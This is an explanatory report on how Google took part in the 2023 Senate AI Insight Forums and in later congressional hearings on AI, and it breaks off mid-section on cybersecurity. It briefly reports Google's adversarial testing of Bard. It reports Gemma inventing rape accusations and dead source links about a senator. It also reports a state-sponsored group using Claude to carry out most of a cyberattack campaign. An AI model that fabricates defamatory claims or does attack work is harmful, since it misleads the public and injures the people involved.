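# Google before the US Congress on AI: the 2023 Senate AI Insight Forums and later testimony

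## What were the AI Insight Forums, and who represented Google?

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed meetings on artificial intelligence that four US senators held for their colleagues between September and December 2023. The first took place less than a year after ChatGPT's release, when Congress was just beginning to work out whether and how to regulate AI. More than 150 executives, researchers, union leaders and campaigners took part. Google sent people to three of the nine meetings. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, attended the first, and two specialists attended later sessions on high-impact uses of AI and on elections. Google executives have since also testified on AI-related matters at public hearings, which have quite different rules.

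### Why the Senate added forums to its hearings

Chuck Schumer, a Democrat from New York and then the Senate majority leader, devised the forums. He hosted them with Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana, a deliberately even split between the parties. A week before the first meeting, he warned the Senate that nothing would happen if AI became a partisan issue, according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks On The Senate’s First AI Insight Forum*.

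Schumer had set out his reasons in June 2023 in a speech at a Washington think tank, published by Senate Democrats as *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*. He argued that Congress had decades of past law to draw on for labour or health care but almost none for AI, and that even experts were not sure which questions lawmakers should ask. At an ordinary hearing, each witness reads an opening statement and each senator then gets five minutes, often on an unrelated point. Schumer thought AI would have changed into something else before that method produced a policy. He wanted experts who disagreed to argue in front of senators while the senators listened. Committees would still hold hearings and write the bills. By his count, they had already held at least eight hearings on AI.

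It is harder to find out what a company said at a forum than at a hearing. Hearings are usually open, and witnesses answer members' questions on the record. The forums were closed to the press and public, and the hosts steered the conversation. Senators at the first forum would not be able to make remarks or question the speakers, according to a notice obtained by Axios (2023). They could submit questions in writing, according to The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation*.

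The written record is also uneven. In May 2024 the hosts, as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a policy document, the Senate AI roadmap, with a full list of participants in its appendix. The appendix links to participants' written statements for every forum except the first, for which it gives only names. It has statements from the two Google specialists but none from Pichai or Walker, the company's most senior representatives. Gabby Miller followed the whole series for the news site Tech Policy Press. Her *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023) traced what little the public knew of the first meeting to official statements, participants' remarks to reporters and leaks.

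### The session of 13 September 2023

The first forum ran for three hours in the morning and three in the afternoon, with an hour's break between. All 22 invited speakers were due at the morning session, which Schumer was to chair. Rounds was to run the afternoon session. Seddiq reported beforehand in *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* that at least a few of the technology executives would leave before the afternoon and have deputies take their place. Schumer had asked anyone leaving early to provide a high-ranking deputy.

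Each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and then Schumer and Rounds led a group discussion, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (2023). Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, remembered the format slightly differently, as several rounds of three-minute turns with arguments between the speakers. The afternoon was for "big questions" and a first look at subjects for later forums.

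Schumer told reporters that more than 60 of the 100 senators had come. Axios' *Musk, other tech giants agree legislation needed to regulate AI* gives that figure for the morning session, while Miller puts attendance at more than 65. Turnout was high even though most of the senators had to sit silently.

Besides Pichai, the attendees included the heads of Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, along with Elon Musk of Tesla and X, and Bill Gates. They also included the leaders of the AFL-CIO (the main US union federation), the American Federation of Teachers, the Writers Guild, two civil rights organisations and the film studios' trade association. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley researcher who studies bias in algorithms, was the only academic. Miller estimated that about 60% of the participants came from high-profile technology companies.

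The roadmap's appendix lists 31 people for that day, not 22. The nine extra people appear to be the deputies, because in exactly nine cases the list has a second person from the same organisation, such as Brad Smith with Satya Nadella for Microsoft, Nick Clegg with Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, and Walker with Pichai for Google. The appendix does not separate morning from afternoon, so it doesn't show which session Walker attended, or whether he sat in for Pichai or alongside him.

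### Where Google was and was not

The table follows the appendix, which gives each forum's date and participants.

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Subject | People listed | From Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 September | Inaugural forum | 31 | Sundar Pichai, Kent Walker |
| 2 | 24 October | Supporting US innovation in AI | 21 | None |
| 3 | 1 November | AI and the workforce | 15 | None |
| 4 | 1 November | High-impact uses of AI | 16 | Tulsee Doshi |
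| 5 | 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | Dave Vorhaus |
| 6 | 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | None |
| 7 | 29 November | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | 19 | None |
| 8 | 6 December | Safeguarding against AI risks | 17 | None |
| 9 | 6 December | National security | 21 | None |

Tulsee Doshi was head of product for responsible AI, and Dave Vorhaus was director for global election integrity. Both worked on the subject of their forum, and neither was a lobbyist or a top executive by title. They also spoke to smaller audiences than Pichai had. The Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* reported that senators had votes on a spending package on 1 November and that mostly staff attended. Sixteen people shared two hours in Doshi's session. On 8 November, Miller counted eleven senators besides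 the hosts who attended at least part of one of the day's two forums.

Three of the six forums with no listed Google participant bore closely on the company's interests. The innovation forum dealt with federal research funding. The privacy and liability forum covered who should be responsible for harm when one firm builds a model and another puts it into a product. The forum on AI risks discussed catastrophic outcomes and included two of Google's direct competitors. OpenAI sent Aleksander Madry, its head of preparedness, and Anthropic sent Jared Kaplan, a co-founder.

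The list is not evidence that Google avoided a subject, because neither the appendix nor Miller's tracker records whom the hosts invited or who declined. Google appears at three forums, compared with four for Microsoft and two each for Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, so its attendance was not unusually low. None of the five appears at the forums on innovation or on privacy and liability. Google's absence stands out only at the risk forum, where Microsoft and Meta were also absent.

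Trade associations may also have represented Google indirectly. Gary Shapiro, chief executive of the Consumer Technology Association, a large industry body, attended the privacy and liability forum, but the appendix doesn't list the association's members, so it is unclear whether he represented Google. Seddiq does identify Google as a member of the Information Technology Industry Council, along with IBM, Meta and Microsoft. But the council's president, Jason Oxman, spoke at the forum on high-impact uses, where Doshi already represented Google.

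Eric Schmidt, who once ran Google, took part in the first and ninth forums but did not represent the company. News reports regularly introduced him as Google's former chief executive, but the appendix lists him both times as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation he founded. Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023) also names him separately from Pichai, as the "ex-CEO".

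### The dispute over closed doors

Senators from both parties attacked the first forum before it began. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and a member of Schumer's leadership team, said that if technology billionaires wanted to lobby Congress, they could do it in public. She told the Washington Examiner, in *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023), that the Senate could already hear from executives in hearings, where some witnesses are sworn in and senators get to ask tough questions. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called the event a "giant cocktail party for big tech" and stayed outside talking to reporters.

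Others objected more mildly. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, thanked Schumer for organising the forum but said it should have been public. Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, also didn't see why it had to be closed, but found it helpful.

Schumer answered that he wanted the participants to speak frankly to one another. He told reporters that some later forums would be open, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer claims ‘some consensus’ on AI legislation after forum* (2023). Miller still described the series as private when it ended in December.

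The evidence on whether privacy made the talk franker comes from participants, and it is better for the later forums than for the first. Mike Capps, who ran the software company Howso and spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, that the senators' questions were strong and well informed. He credited the closed format with keeping the discussion focused, since nobody was looking for a partisan moment on television. Participants in the fourth forum, which Doshi attended, gave Miller a more mixed picture. People could speak more freely than at a hearing, which was partly why the head of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI took up much of the time. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to return to discrimination in banking but never got the chance.

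The argument that closed doors encourage candour is weaker for the 13 September forum. Speaking for three minutes in front of some 60 senators is closer to giving a set speech than to having a private conversation, and some of the speeches were not private anyway. IBM gave reporters a preview of its chief executive's remarks, and Axios had a copy of Zuckerberg's. The discussion that followed was held in private, but it leaked within hours. Pichai, however, declined to give reporters specifics.

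Critics also objected to the guest list. The campaign group Fight for the Future wanted more organisations representing Black, brown, disabled and queer people, Axios (2023) reported, and more than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer asking for a voice. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, estimated the attendees' combined wealth at $550 billion and doubted that such a gathering could represent the public. According to Lazzaro (2023), in *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I*, Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, thought this was the right group to invite if Senate staff wanted pictures with AI celebrities. Clément Delangue, chief executive of the AI company Hugging Face and one of those invited, publicly conceded that the list might not be the most representative.

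Young challenged the critics to say who was missing. Rounds correctly pointed out that the executives competed with one another and held different views, though rivals can still share an interest in light regulation. The forums also had less likely supporters. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent and longtime critic of corporate power, saw nothing wrong with "having a dialogue and listening". Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat whose subcommittee had already heard the leaders of Microsoft and OpenAI in public, said he would learn from any source willing to share facts. Raji, who had more reason than most to feel outnumbered, thought the organisers had taken care to make the conversation as balanced as possible.

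The critics were largely right about the guest list for the first forum, which was one of the most lopsided. It also drew the most senators and was the only forum that Google's chief executive attended. Later guest lists were more balanced. Miller counted 108 participants across the first six forums, including 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. The improvement did not last to the end, as the national security forum included two civil liberties groups and one union, but most participants came from technology and defence firms.

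Sanders later held his own private Senate briefing on AI. He invited three researchers who study the technology's risks and no company executives, according to The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*.

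## What did Google tell the forums, and what did it seek on research funding?

At the first forum, Google's Sundar Pichai asked for federal support for research, skilled immigration, wider use of AI and help for workers. Tulsee Doshi and Dave Vorhaus, who spoke at later forums, mostly described what the company was already doing. None of the three is known to have asked for a specific law regulating AI. The senators' roadmap of May 2024 recommended far more research money than Google had publicly asked for, but Congress has been slow to turn the plan into law.

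### Pichai's four roles for Congress

The public knows Pichai's remarks to the first forum through press quotation, whereas Meta posted its chief executive's speech online as *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum* (2023). The most useful account of Pichai's remarks is a CNBC report, carried by NBC Bay Area, that drew on his prepared text. Pichai saw four roles for Congress. It could support innovation, for instance by investing in research and development or by changing immigration law to attract skilled workers. It could also drive greater use of AI in government, apply AI to big problems such as detecting cancer, and help workers through the transition with an agenda "that benefits everyone". ETCentric's *Tech Titans Convene in Washington for First AI Insight Forum* (2023) adds only that he stressed what AI could do for health and energy.

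Research money was one example under the first of the four roles, and the quoted passage gives no sum, agency or bill. All four roles suited Google, which sells AI and cloud computing and competes for foreign engineers. None would restrict what an AI company may build or sell. Zuckerberg, in his published text, at least said that Congress should support both innovation and safeguards.

That contrast is tentative, because reporters quoted only a small part of Pichai's text, and he may have discussed safeguards elsewhere in it or departed from it in the room. He had also supported regulation in principle. In March 2023, responding to an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, he said AI was "too important an area not to regulate" and also too important not to regulate well, as quoted by Fortune (2023).

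### The show of hands

At the first forum, Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI. He told reporters outside that every person raised a hand, according to the transcript *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. Pichai was presumably one of them.

Pichai's raised hand is very weak evidence of Google's view, because the question left out everything on which the participants disagreed. Elon Musk wanted a federal department of AI, while others preferred to use existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards. Schumer said that the morning session had not gone into detail on whether AI developers should need a licence, and that opinions varied on whether a "light touch" was right. Axios' *Schumer previews the next AI forum* (2023) called how to regulate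 AI "a big question mark". Pichai also had little to gain by keeping his hand down in front of some 60 senators, and he had already given the same answer in public six months earlier.

The hosts also described the consensus more vaguely each time, and Google could have accepted any version without accepting a binding rule. In September, they said it was that government should help regulate AI. In October, Schumer told the Senate in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks* that everyone agreed government had to be "involved". By May 2024, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group was saying that participants agreed government had a role in fostering innovation while setting appropriate guardrails.

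### Doshi on high-impact uses

The fourth forum covered AI in areas such as lending, housing, health care, education and criminal justice. The six-page *Written statement of Tulsee Doshi, Google* (Doshi, 2023) began with examples of AI's benefits. Google offered free flood forecasts and tracked wildfires by satellite. It was working on AI screening for breast, colon and lung cancer, and on a model to cover the 1,000 most widely spoken languages. The company estimated that fuel-saving routes in Google Maps had prevented more than 2.4 million metric tons of emissions since October 2021.

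Apart from those on health care, these examples have little to do with the forum's subject. Doshi named unfair bias as a concern, but she did not discuss what happens when an AI system helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a home.

Most of the statement describes three practices Google followed with generative AI. The first was to design for responsibility, which meant identifying possible harms before building a product, choosing training data and filters to reduce those harms, and releasing the product to a small group of testers before everyone else.

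The second was adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Hundreds of Google employees had volunteered to test Bard, the company's chatbot at the time, in this way before its release. The tests showed that Bard could come across as a person, so Google restricted Bard's use of the word "I". Google already rewarded outside researchers who reported security flaws, and it was extending those rewards to cover attacks specific to generative AI.

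The third practice was to give users simple explanations. Google labelled some early products as experiments and gave Bard a button for checking its answers against Google Search. It had also published a technical report on PaLM 2, the model behind Bard.

Doshi then described SynthID, a tool that Google DeepMind had just launched. It adds a watermark to an image's pixels that software can detect but people can't see. A second component estimates whether the image came from Imagen, Google's image generator. Doshi conceded that the system was not infallible, but said internal tests had shown it to be accurate even after common kinds of editing. She gave no error rate. Checking for Imagen's watermark also wouldn't help detect fakes made with another company's generator.

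In the six pages, she asked for neither binding law nor federal money. She came closest to discussing public policy when she mentioned Google's voluntary commitments to the White House and praised the work of the White House and the forums. Everything she described was voluntary, and Google could stop doing it.

The format allowed Doshi to discuss legislation. Miller reported that Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist at the same forum, used his statement to suggest that policymakers consider minimum performance requirements for AI in especially consequential decisions. Google sent Doshi to a forum on high-impact AI, but she did not indicate in her statement which rules the company would accept. She may have written about products because her job was to build them.

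### Vorhaus on elections

A week later the fifth forum took up elections. The four-page *Written statement of Dave Vorhaus, Google* (Vorhaus, 2023) followed much the same pattern. Vorhaus described how Google directed voters to official information, protected campaigns from hackers and removed abuse from its platforms. Through a partner organisation, the company had helped secure more than 380 campaigns since 2020 and given out over 20,000 physical security keys. Its threat analysts were tracking more than 270 targeted or government-backed attacker groups from more than 50 countries.

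Vorhaus said in his statement that people could misuse language models to spread false information about elections, but that Google was also testing a prototype that used such models to enforce its own policies. Staff hoped to train a model to find a particular kind of abuse in days rather than the weeks or months it had previously taken. He called the early results impressive but gave no figures.

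His most concrete news was that later that month, Google would start requiring election advertisers to disclose when an ad contained material that was digitally altered or generated, including with AI. YouTube, which Google owns, was working on its own disclosure policy, according to The Hill (2023).

Vorhaus did not say whether Congress should make such disclosure compulsory for everyone, though he almost certainly knew the question was before it. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat who chaired the committee that oversees federal elections, was leading a bill to require disclaimers on political ads with AI-generated content. In *Klobuchar Statement on Google's Announcement Requiring Disclosure on Political Ads*, she welcomed the company's rule as a step in the right direction but said the country could not rely solely on voluntary commitments. Her objection is strong because Google's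 rule applied only to ads on its own platforms.

In a later letter to Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, Google reported that it had extended SynthID to text and video. It also said it was the first technology company to introduce such a rule for election ads.

Doshi and Vorhaus both ended by describing the same two research funds in almost the same words. Vorhaus introduced them with a line about "high impact AI", the subject of Doshi's forum rather than his, so Google probably supplied the passage to both. One fund was a $20 million Digital Futures Fund, run through Google's charitable arm, for research and discussion on AI safety and responsibility. The other was an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, which Google had set up with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Together the funds come to about a thousandth of the annual government spending on AI that the roadmap would recommend.

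### The $32 billion target

In their roadmap, the senators proposed spending at least $32 billion a year on AI innovation outside defence. They took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body created by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The commission had proposed spending $8 billion in fiscal year 2024, $16 billion in 2025 and $32 billion a year from 2026.

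Schumer told reporters after the first forum that one participant had called for $32 billion, but he did not say who. The main endorsement came at the second forum, on innovation, where Google had no seat. According to the hosts' summary, all 21 participants agreed that the government should spend at least what the commission had recommended. They included the heads of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, so support was not limited to industry. Still, Miller found that industry representatives concentrated on research funding, and FedScoop (2023) also reported a focus on it, along with technology immigration.

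At the ninth forum, Matthew Biggs, president of a union for professional and technical workers, objected when technology executives urged the government to "make big bets on AI". He reminded them that the bets would use billions of taxpayers' dollars and needed strict oversight.

Money was not the only one of Pichai's themes to reach the roadmap. All four of his roles for Congress have a counterpart there.

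| Pichai's role for Congress | Recommendations in the roadmap |
|---|---|
| Research investment and skilled immigration | At least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI; committees to consider legislation on high-skilled immigration |
| More AI in government | Funding to modernise federal services; simpler purchasing of AI systems that have met testing standards |
| AI for big problems, such as detecting cancer | "Grand Challenge" programmes in science, engineering and medicine; support for AI at the National Institutes of Health |
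| Help for workers in transition | Legislation on training and retraining; support for a bill to track automation's effects on jobs |

The table shows that Google had little reason to be disappointed with the document, but the match is not good evidence that Google shaped it. Most of these ideas were popular with other companies, universities and senators of both parties well before the forums.

### Was the roadmap specific only about what industry wanted?

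Critics complained that the roadmap was specific about the industry's priorities but vague about harms. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, had told Miller after the fourth forum that she hoped regulation would protect individuals and not just corporations, since corporations "are good at protecting themselves".

The text largely supports the critics. The senators gave an annual figure for funding, named the agencies and in several cases cited bills by number, but on harms they mostly asked committees to study the issues. Committees were to "explore if and when" AI systems might have to be explainable, work out what circumstances would justify compulsory testing before release, and consider whether the law needed new or clearer standards on liability. On bias, the senators acknowledged that "some have concerns". They urged companies not to release systems that fail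 to meet industry standards, which leaves the industry to decide what those standards are. For elections, they encouraged watermarking and "robust protections" against false AI-generated content, and Vorhaus had already told them that Google was working on both.

The senators did, however, support a strong, comprehensive federal privacy law and listed what it should cover, including limits on data collection and rules for data brokers. They wanted legislation to ensure that bans on child sexual abuse material cover AI-generated images. They also suggested considering a ban on AI for social scoring, the rating of citizens by their behaviour. Some of the money was for NIST's testing work, the US AI Safety Institute and helping local election offices prepare for AI, rather than for industry. The wording on immigration, which mattered to Google, was as tentative as anything on harms.

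The hosts had already partly answered the criticism in their introduction, which describes the roadmap as a set of areas where they had found consensus and "not an exhaustive menu of policy proposals". Committees were to do the drafting. This is a fair account of how the Senate works, and it explains the imbalance fairly well, because two Democrats and two Republicans could agree on spending more easily than on restrictions. But it also meant that companies such as Google could support nearly everything in the document without knowing what rules might follow.

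### What Congress has done since

One of the roadmap's most specific requests was for Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act, which would permanently establish the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in law at the National Science Foundation. NAIRR is meant to give researchers computing power and data that are otherwise held mostly by a few large companies, including Google.

Brewer (2026) reports in *One rare bipartisan AI bill is moving through Congress* that a pilot version has run since early 2024 and supported more than 600 projects across all 50 states. The Biden administration launched the pilot, and the Trump administration endorsed it in its AI Action Plan. But the act had still not passed when the article appeared on 1 July 2026, more than two years after the roadmap. Senators had recently reintroduced it, and its sponsors included three of the four forum hosts (Young, Heinrich and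 Rounds). The House had a companion bill.

Brewer works in government affairs for Cognizant, an IT services company, and was arguing for the bill. She expects the largest cloud companies to benefit too, because public research could reduce energy use and guide the design of better hardware. That is plausible, and it would help to explain why big technology companies have put up so little resistance to a programme meant to reduce researchers' dependence on them. The bill also imposes no new compliance duties.

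Other parts of the plan have made limited progress. In June 2026 the House science committee approved a bill to put the federal AI standards centre, the successor to the AI Safety Institute, into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money through separate appropriations. That same month, House members from both parties proposed a broader framework that would write existing federal AI programmes into law and override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

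Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that 11 AI bills had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senate Republicans blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills with binding safeguards, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Fiscal year 2026, the first for which the commission had wanted the full $32 billion, ended on 30 September. It is unclear how close actual spending came, because money for AI research is spread across many agencies' budgets.

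Google has become more specific about the last of Pichai's four roles, help for workers. Wall, who heads Google's federal government affairs team, set out the company's support for legislation on the subject in *Google Supports Bipartisan Bills to Prepare U.S. Workforce for AI Transition*. The bills would encourage partnerships between government and business on training and improve the data collected on AI's economic effects, according to Axios' *Inside Google's AI jobs push* (2026). Google also backed a programme with the Manufacturing Institute to train 40,000 workers in AI skills. Axios noted that unions may instead want more bargaining power and stronger protections at work. Those would put obligations on employers, whereas the measures Google endorsed mainly offer training and information.

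## What has Google said at public hearings on AI?

Google staff testified at at least six congressional hearings between June 2023 and June 2026 where AI was the subject or came up in passing. They mostly described how other people misuse AI and what Google does about it. YouTube made the company's clearest request for an AI law when it asked Congress to pass a bill on AI copies of people's voices and faces. Nobody from Google testified at the three Senate hearings in 2023 that dealt most directly with regulating AI.

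### The oversight hearings of 2023

Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley led the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, which held those three hearings. Google did not testify at any of them, according to the official records. For 16 May, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) lists Sam Altman of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. The committee's record for 25 July, also titled *Oversight of A.I* (2024), lists Dario Amodei of Anthropic and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2025) lists William Dally of Nvidia, Brad Smith of Microsoft and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog for 12 September, the day before Pichai attended the first forum.

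By September, Blumenthal and Hawley had a legislative framework that included an independent oversight body and licences for companies doing high-risk AI development. Smith told the senators he supported both ideas. Google was absent and did not have to take a public position on either. The records don't show whether the senators had invited anyone from the company, so it may not have chosen to stay away.

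Google did appear at these later or less prominent hearings.

| Date | Witness | Committee | Subject | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 June 2023 | Laura Sheridan, head of patent policy | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | AI and patents | Main subject |
| 18 September 2024 | Kent Walker, president of global affairs | Senate Intelligence | Foreign threats to elections | One part |
| 21 May 2025 | Suzana Carlos, YouTube's head of music policy | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | AI deepfakes | Main subject |
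| 29 October 2025 | Markham Erickson, vice president for government affairs and public policy | Senate Commerce | Government pressure on platforms to remove content | In passing |
| 17 December 2025 | Royal Hansen, vice president for privacy, safety and security engineering | Two House Homeland Security subcommittees | Quantum computing, AI and cloud security | One of three subjects |
| 4 June 2026 | Sandra Joyce, vice president of Google Threat Intelligence | House Homeland Security subcommittee | Advanced AI and cybersecurity | Main subject |

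### Patents: leave the law alone

Sheridan testified to a different Judiciary subcommittee, between the first and second oversight hearings. Its chairman, Delaware Democrat Chris Coons, wanted to know whether inventions made with AI should qualify for patents and, if so, who counts as the inventor. He already favoured changing the law on what can be patented, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2024).

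Google wanted no such change. Sheridan (2023), in *Written Testimony of Ms. Laura Sheridan*, argued that AI is a tool and that the people using it are the inventors. They may design a system for a particular purpose, recognise that one of its outputs is inventive, or build an invention on that output. For example, engineers designed Google's model for proposing computer chip layouts, and they analyse and modify what it produces. Her requests for the Patent Office included guidance on inventorship and better technical training for its examiners.

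Senator Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, followed up in writing. In *Responses from Laura Sheridan*, Sheridan (2023) told him that Google saw no need to let anyone name an AI as an inventor and opposed a new kind of intellectual property right for data. She also said the existing eligibility rules had not stopped Google from getting AI patents. Her answer is good evidence of how the rules affect Google, which has one of the largest collections of AI patents, but weak evidence of how they affect smaller applicants.

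Tillis also asked what specific action Congress should and should not take on AI. Sheridan praised NIST's framework for managing AI risks and pointed to comments that Google had sent to government agencies, but she did not name any law.

### Elections: no "sea change" yet

Walker, who had attended the first forum with Pichai, testified about foreign interference seven weeks before the 2024 presidential election. Most of what he described was ordinary hacking and propaganda. An Iranian group had targeted the personal email accounts of about a dozen people linked to Joe Biden or Donald Trump and gotten into the Gmail account of a prominent political consultant. Google had also shut down more than 11,000 YouTube channels tied to Russian influence operations that year, and more than 22,000 tied to Chinese ones.

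In *Written Testimony of Kent Walker*, Walker (2024) reported that some foreign governments were experimenting with AI to produce fake websites, misleading articles and automated social media posts more efficiently. He said Google had "not yet seen AI bring about a sea change" in these tactics, but added that the company might not see everything. He did not say how many operations had used AI, so senators had little to check his judgement against.

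Walker was more specific about Google's own products than Vorhaus had been at the elections forum ten months earlier. Google had stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering election-related prompts and put similar restrictions on AI summaries in Search and on image generation. Walker explained that the technology could make mistakes as news broke. He also said that Google's disclosure rule for election ads exempted minor edits such as cropping and colour correction.

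Like Vorhaus, Walker did not say whether Congress should require everyone to make such disclosures. He instead asked more online services and hardware makers to adopt Content Credentials, a technical standard for attaching information about a file's origin and editing history.

### Digital replicas: support for a law

Carlos testified before the privacy subcommittee that had held the oversight hearings, now led by Marsha Blackburn. The hearing was mainly about the NO FAKES Act, which Blackburn and Coons were leading. According to *Senate Holds Hearing On AI Deepfakes and the NO FAKES Act* (Lima-Strong, 2025), the bill would give people a property right over AI-generated replicas of themselves and a way to have platforms take down unauthorised ones. YouTube had published a statement supporting the bill, which describes replicas as content that simulates a person's image or voice and can mislead.

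Carlos asked Congress to pass the bill. She also supported the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which Trump had signed two days earlier. That law requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a complaint. Coons was delighted to have YouTube's backing and told the hearing that if Google could handle the bill's obligations, other platforms could too.

The bill suited YouTube fairly well. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, said a platform would not be liable for a replica uploaded by a user if it took the replica down and kept it down. A platform would be more likely to be liable if it had more knowledge and control, such as when its own employee uploaded the fake. YouTube already let people request removal of replicas under its privacy policy, and it had handled huge numbers of copyright complaints for years. A single federal law would also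 spare it from a "patchwork of inconsistent legal frameworks".

In *Written Testimony of Suzana Carlos*, Carlos (2025) argued that AI regulation should not penalise companies merely for providing tools that people can use for both permitted and forbidden purposes, a condition she left out of her spoken statement. This matters to Google because it makes video and image generators as well as running YouTube. Justin Brookman of Consumer Reports, a product-testing and consumer advocacy group, thought that developers of tools likely to do harm should have to try to prevent it. His organisation had looked at six voice-cloning services and found that four had no reasonable technical way to ensure that the person being cloned had consented. The two positions are compatible for a general video generator, but they conflict over a product that people mostly use to impersonate others.

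Carlos had more trouble with questions about YouTube's own conduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025) records that Blackburn asked whether YouTube took hours or days to remove a reported replica. Carlos didn't have the figure and promised to send it.

Hawley was much harsher. He cited a Forbes report that YouTube had promoted more than 100 videos showcasing AI deepfake pornography, some with instructions for making it, and asked how much advertising money the company had earned from them. Carlos replied that YouTube's policies banned such content, but that she worked on music policy and did not know the amount.

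Hawley then asked whether YouTube had supplied data to train Gemini or Google's other AI. She answered that it did, "in accordance with our agreements". He pressed her on what this meant for a musician who had only clicked to accept the terms of service. She repeated that YouTube would share data where its agreements allowed. He called that a "huge, huge problem".

Her answer confirmed that Google trains AI on material from YouTube, but she did not say how much, or whether musicians with individually negotiated contracts get better protection. The NO FAKES Act would not settle the matter, because it covers replicas of a person and not the use of that person's recordings as training data. The bill later cleared the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously, according to a 22 June 2026 statement from Rep. Salazar's office, *Rep. Salazar's NO FAKES Act Advances Out of Senate Judiciary Committee*.

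### The Gemma dispute

The Senate Commerce Committee called Erickson to discuss whether the government had pressured technology companies into silencing Americans. Erickson (2025), in *Written Testimony*, told senators that Biden administration officials had pressed YouTube to remove some COVID-19 content and that Google had made its own decisions. He supported "in principle" some of the committee's ideas for laws on how government deals with industry. His statement mentioned AI only in a long list of its benefits, from finding genetic variants in childhood leukaemia to forecasting the monsoon for 38 million Indian farmers.

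Blackburn raised a false story produced by Gemma, a family of Google language models that developers can download and build on. The story said that the conservative activist Robby Starbuck had been accused of child rape and that Blackburn had publicly defended him. Blackburn later quoted Erickson as answering that such "hallucinations" were a known issue with large language models and that Google was "working hard to mitigate them". She told him to shut the model down until Google could control it.

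The next day, 30 October 2025, Blackburn (2025) wrote to Pichai with a second case. Someone had asked Gemma whether Blackburn had ever been accused of rape. It answered that during her 1987 campaign for the Tennessee state senate, a state trooper had alleged a relationship with her that involved non-consensual acts. There was no such trooper and no such accusation, and her campaign was in 1998. Gemma also supplied links to news articles, but they led to error pages or unrelated stories.

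She gave Google a week, until 6 November, to answer four demands:

- explain how and why Gemma had produced the accusations, including whether the fault lay in its training data, its later fine-tuning or the way it generated answers;
- describe what Google had done to find and remove political bias in its Gemma models;
- identify the tests and filters meant to prevent libel, and explain why they had failed;
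- list the measures it would take to remove the false material and stop Gemma from producing more like it.

Google soon withdrew Gemma from AI Studio, a website where people can try its models, but kept it available to developers through a programming interface. In a post on X, the company said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool for answering factual questions. The withdrawal partly met the last demand, since it made it harder for casual users to ask Gemma such questions. But developers could still build Gemma into public products, where the same falsehoods might appear. Google also didn't explain in the post why its tests had missed them.

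Blackburn's complaint about accuracy was much stronger than her complaint about bias. She alleged a "consistent pattern" of bias against conservatives, but in her letter she described only two false stories, both about conservatives, and did not compare them with what Gemma produced about liberals. A model that invents crimes about people of any politics would also produce stories like these. Erickson was right that language models invent things, but that was a poor answer to someone whom the model had just falsely linked to a rape case. Because Google knew about the problem in advance, it had more reason to test for it.

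### Cybersecurity: from experiments to working attacks

Hansen's hearing in December 2025 followed a report by Anthropic that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's Claude model to attack about 30 organisations. Claude had carried out an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wanted to know how companies secure large cloud systems, use AI for defence and limit misuse. It had invited Thomas Kurian, Google Cloud's chief executive, but Hansen testified for the company.

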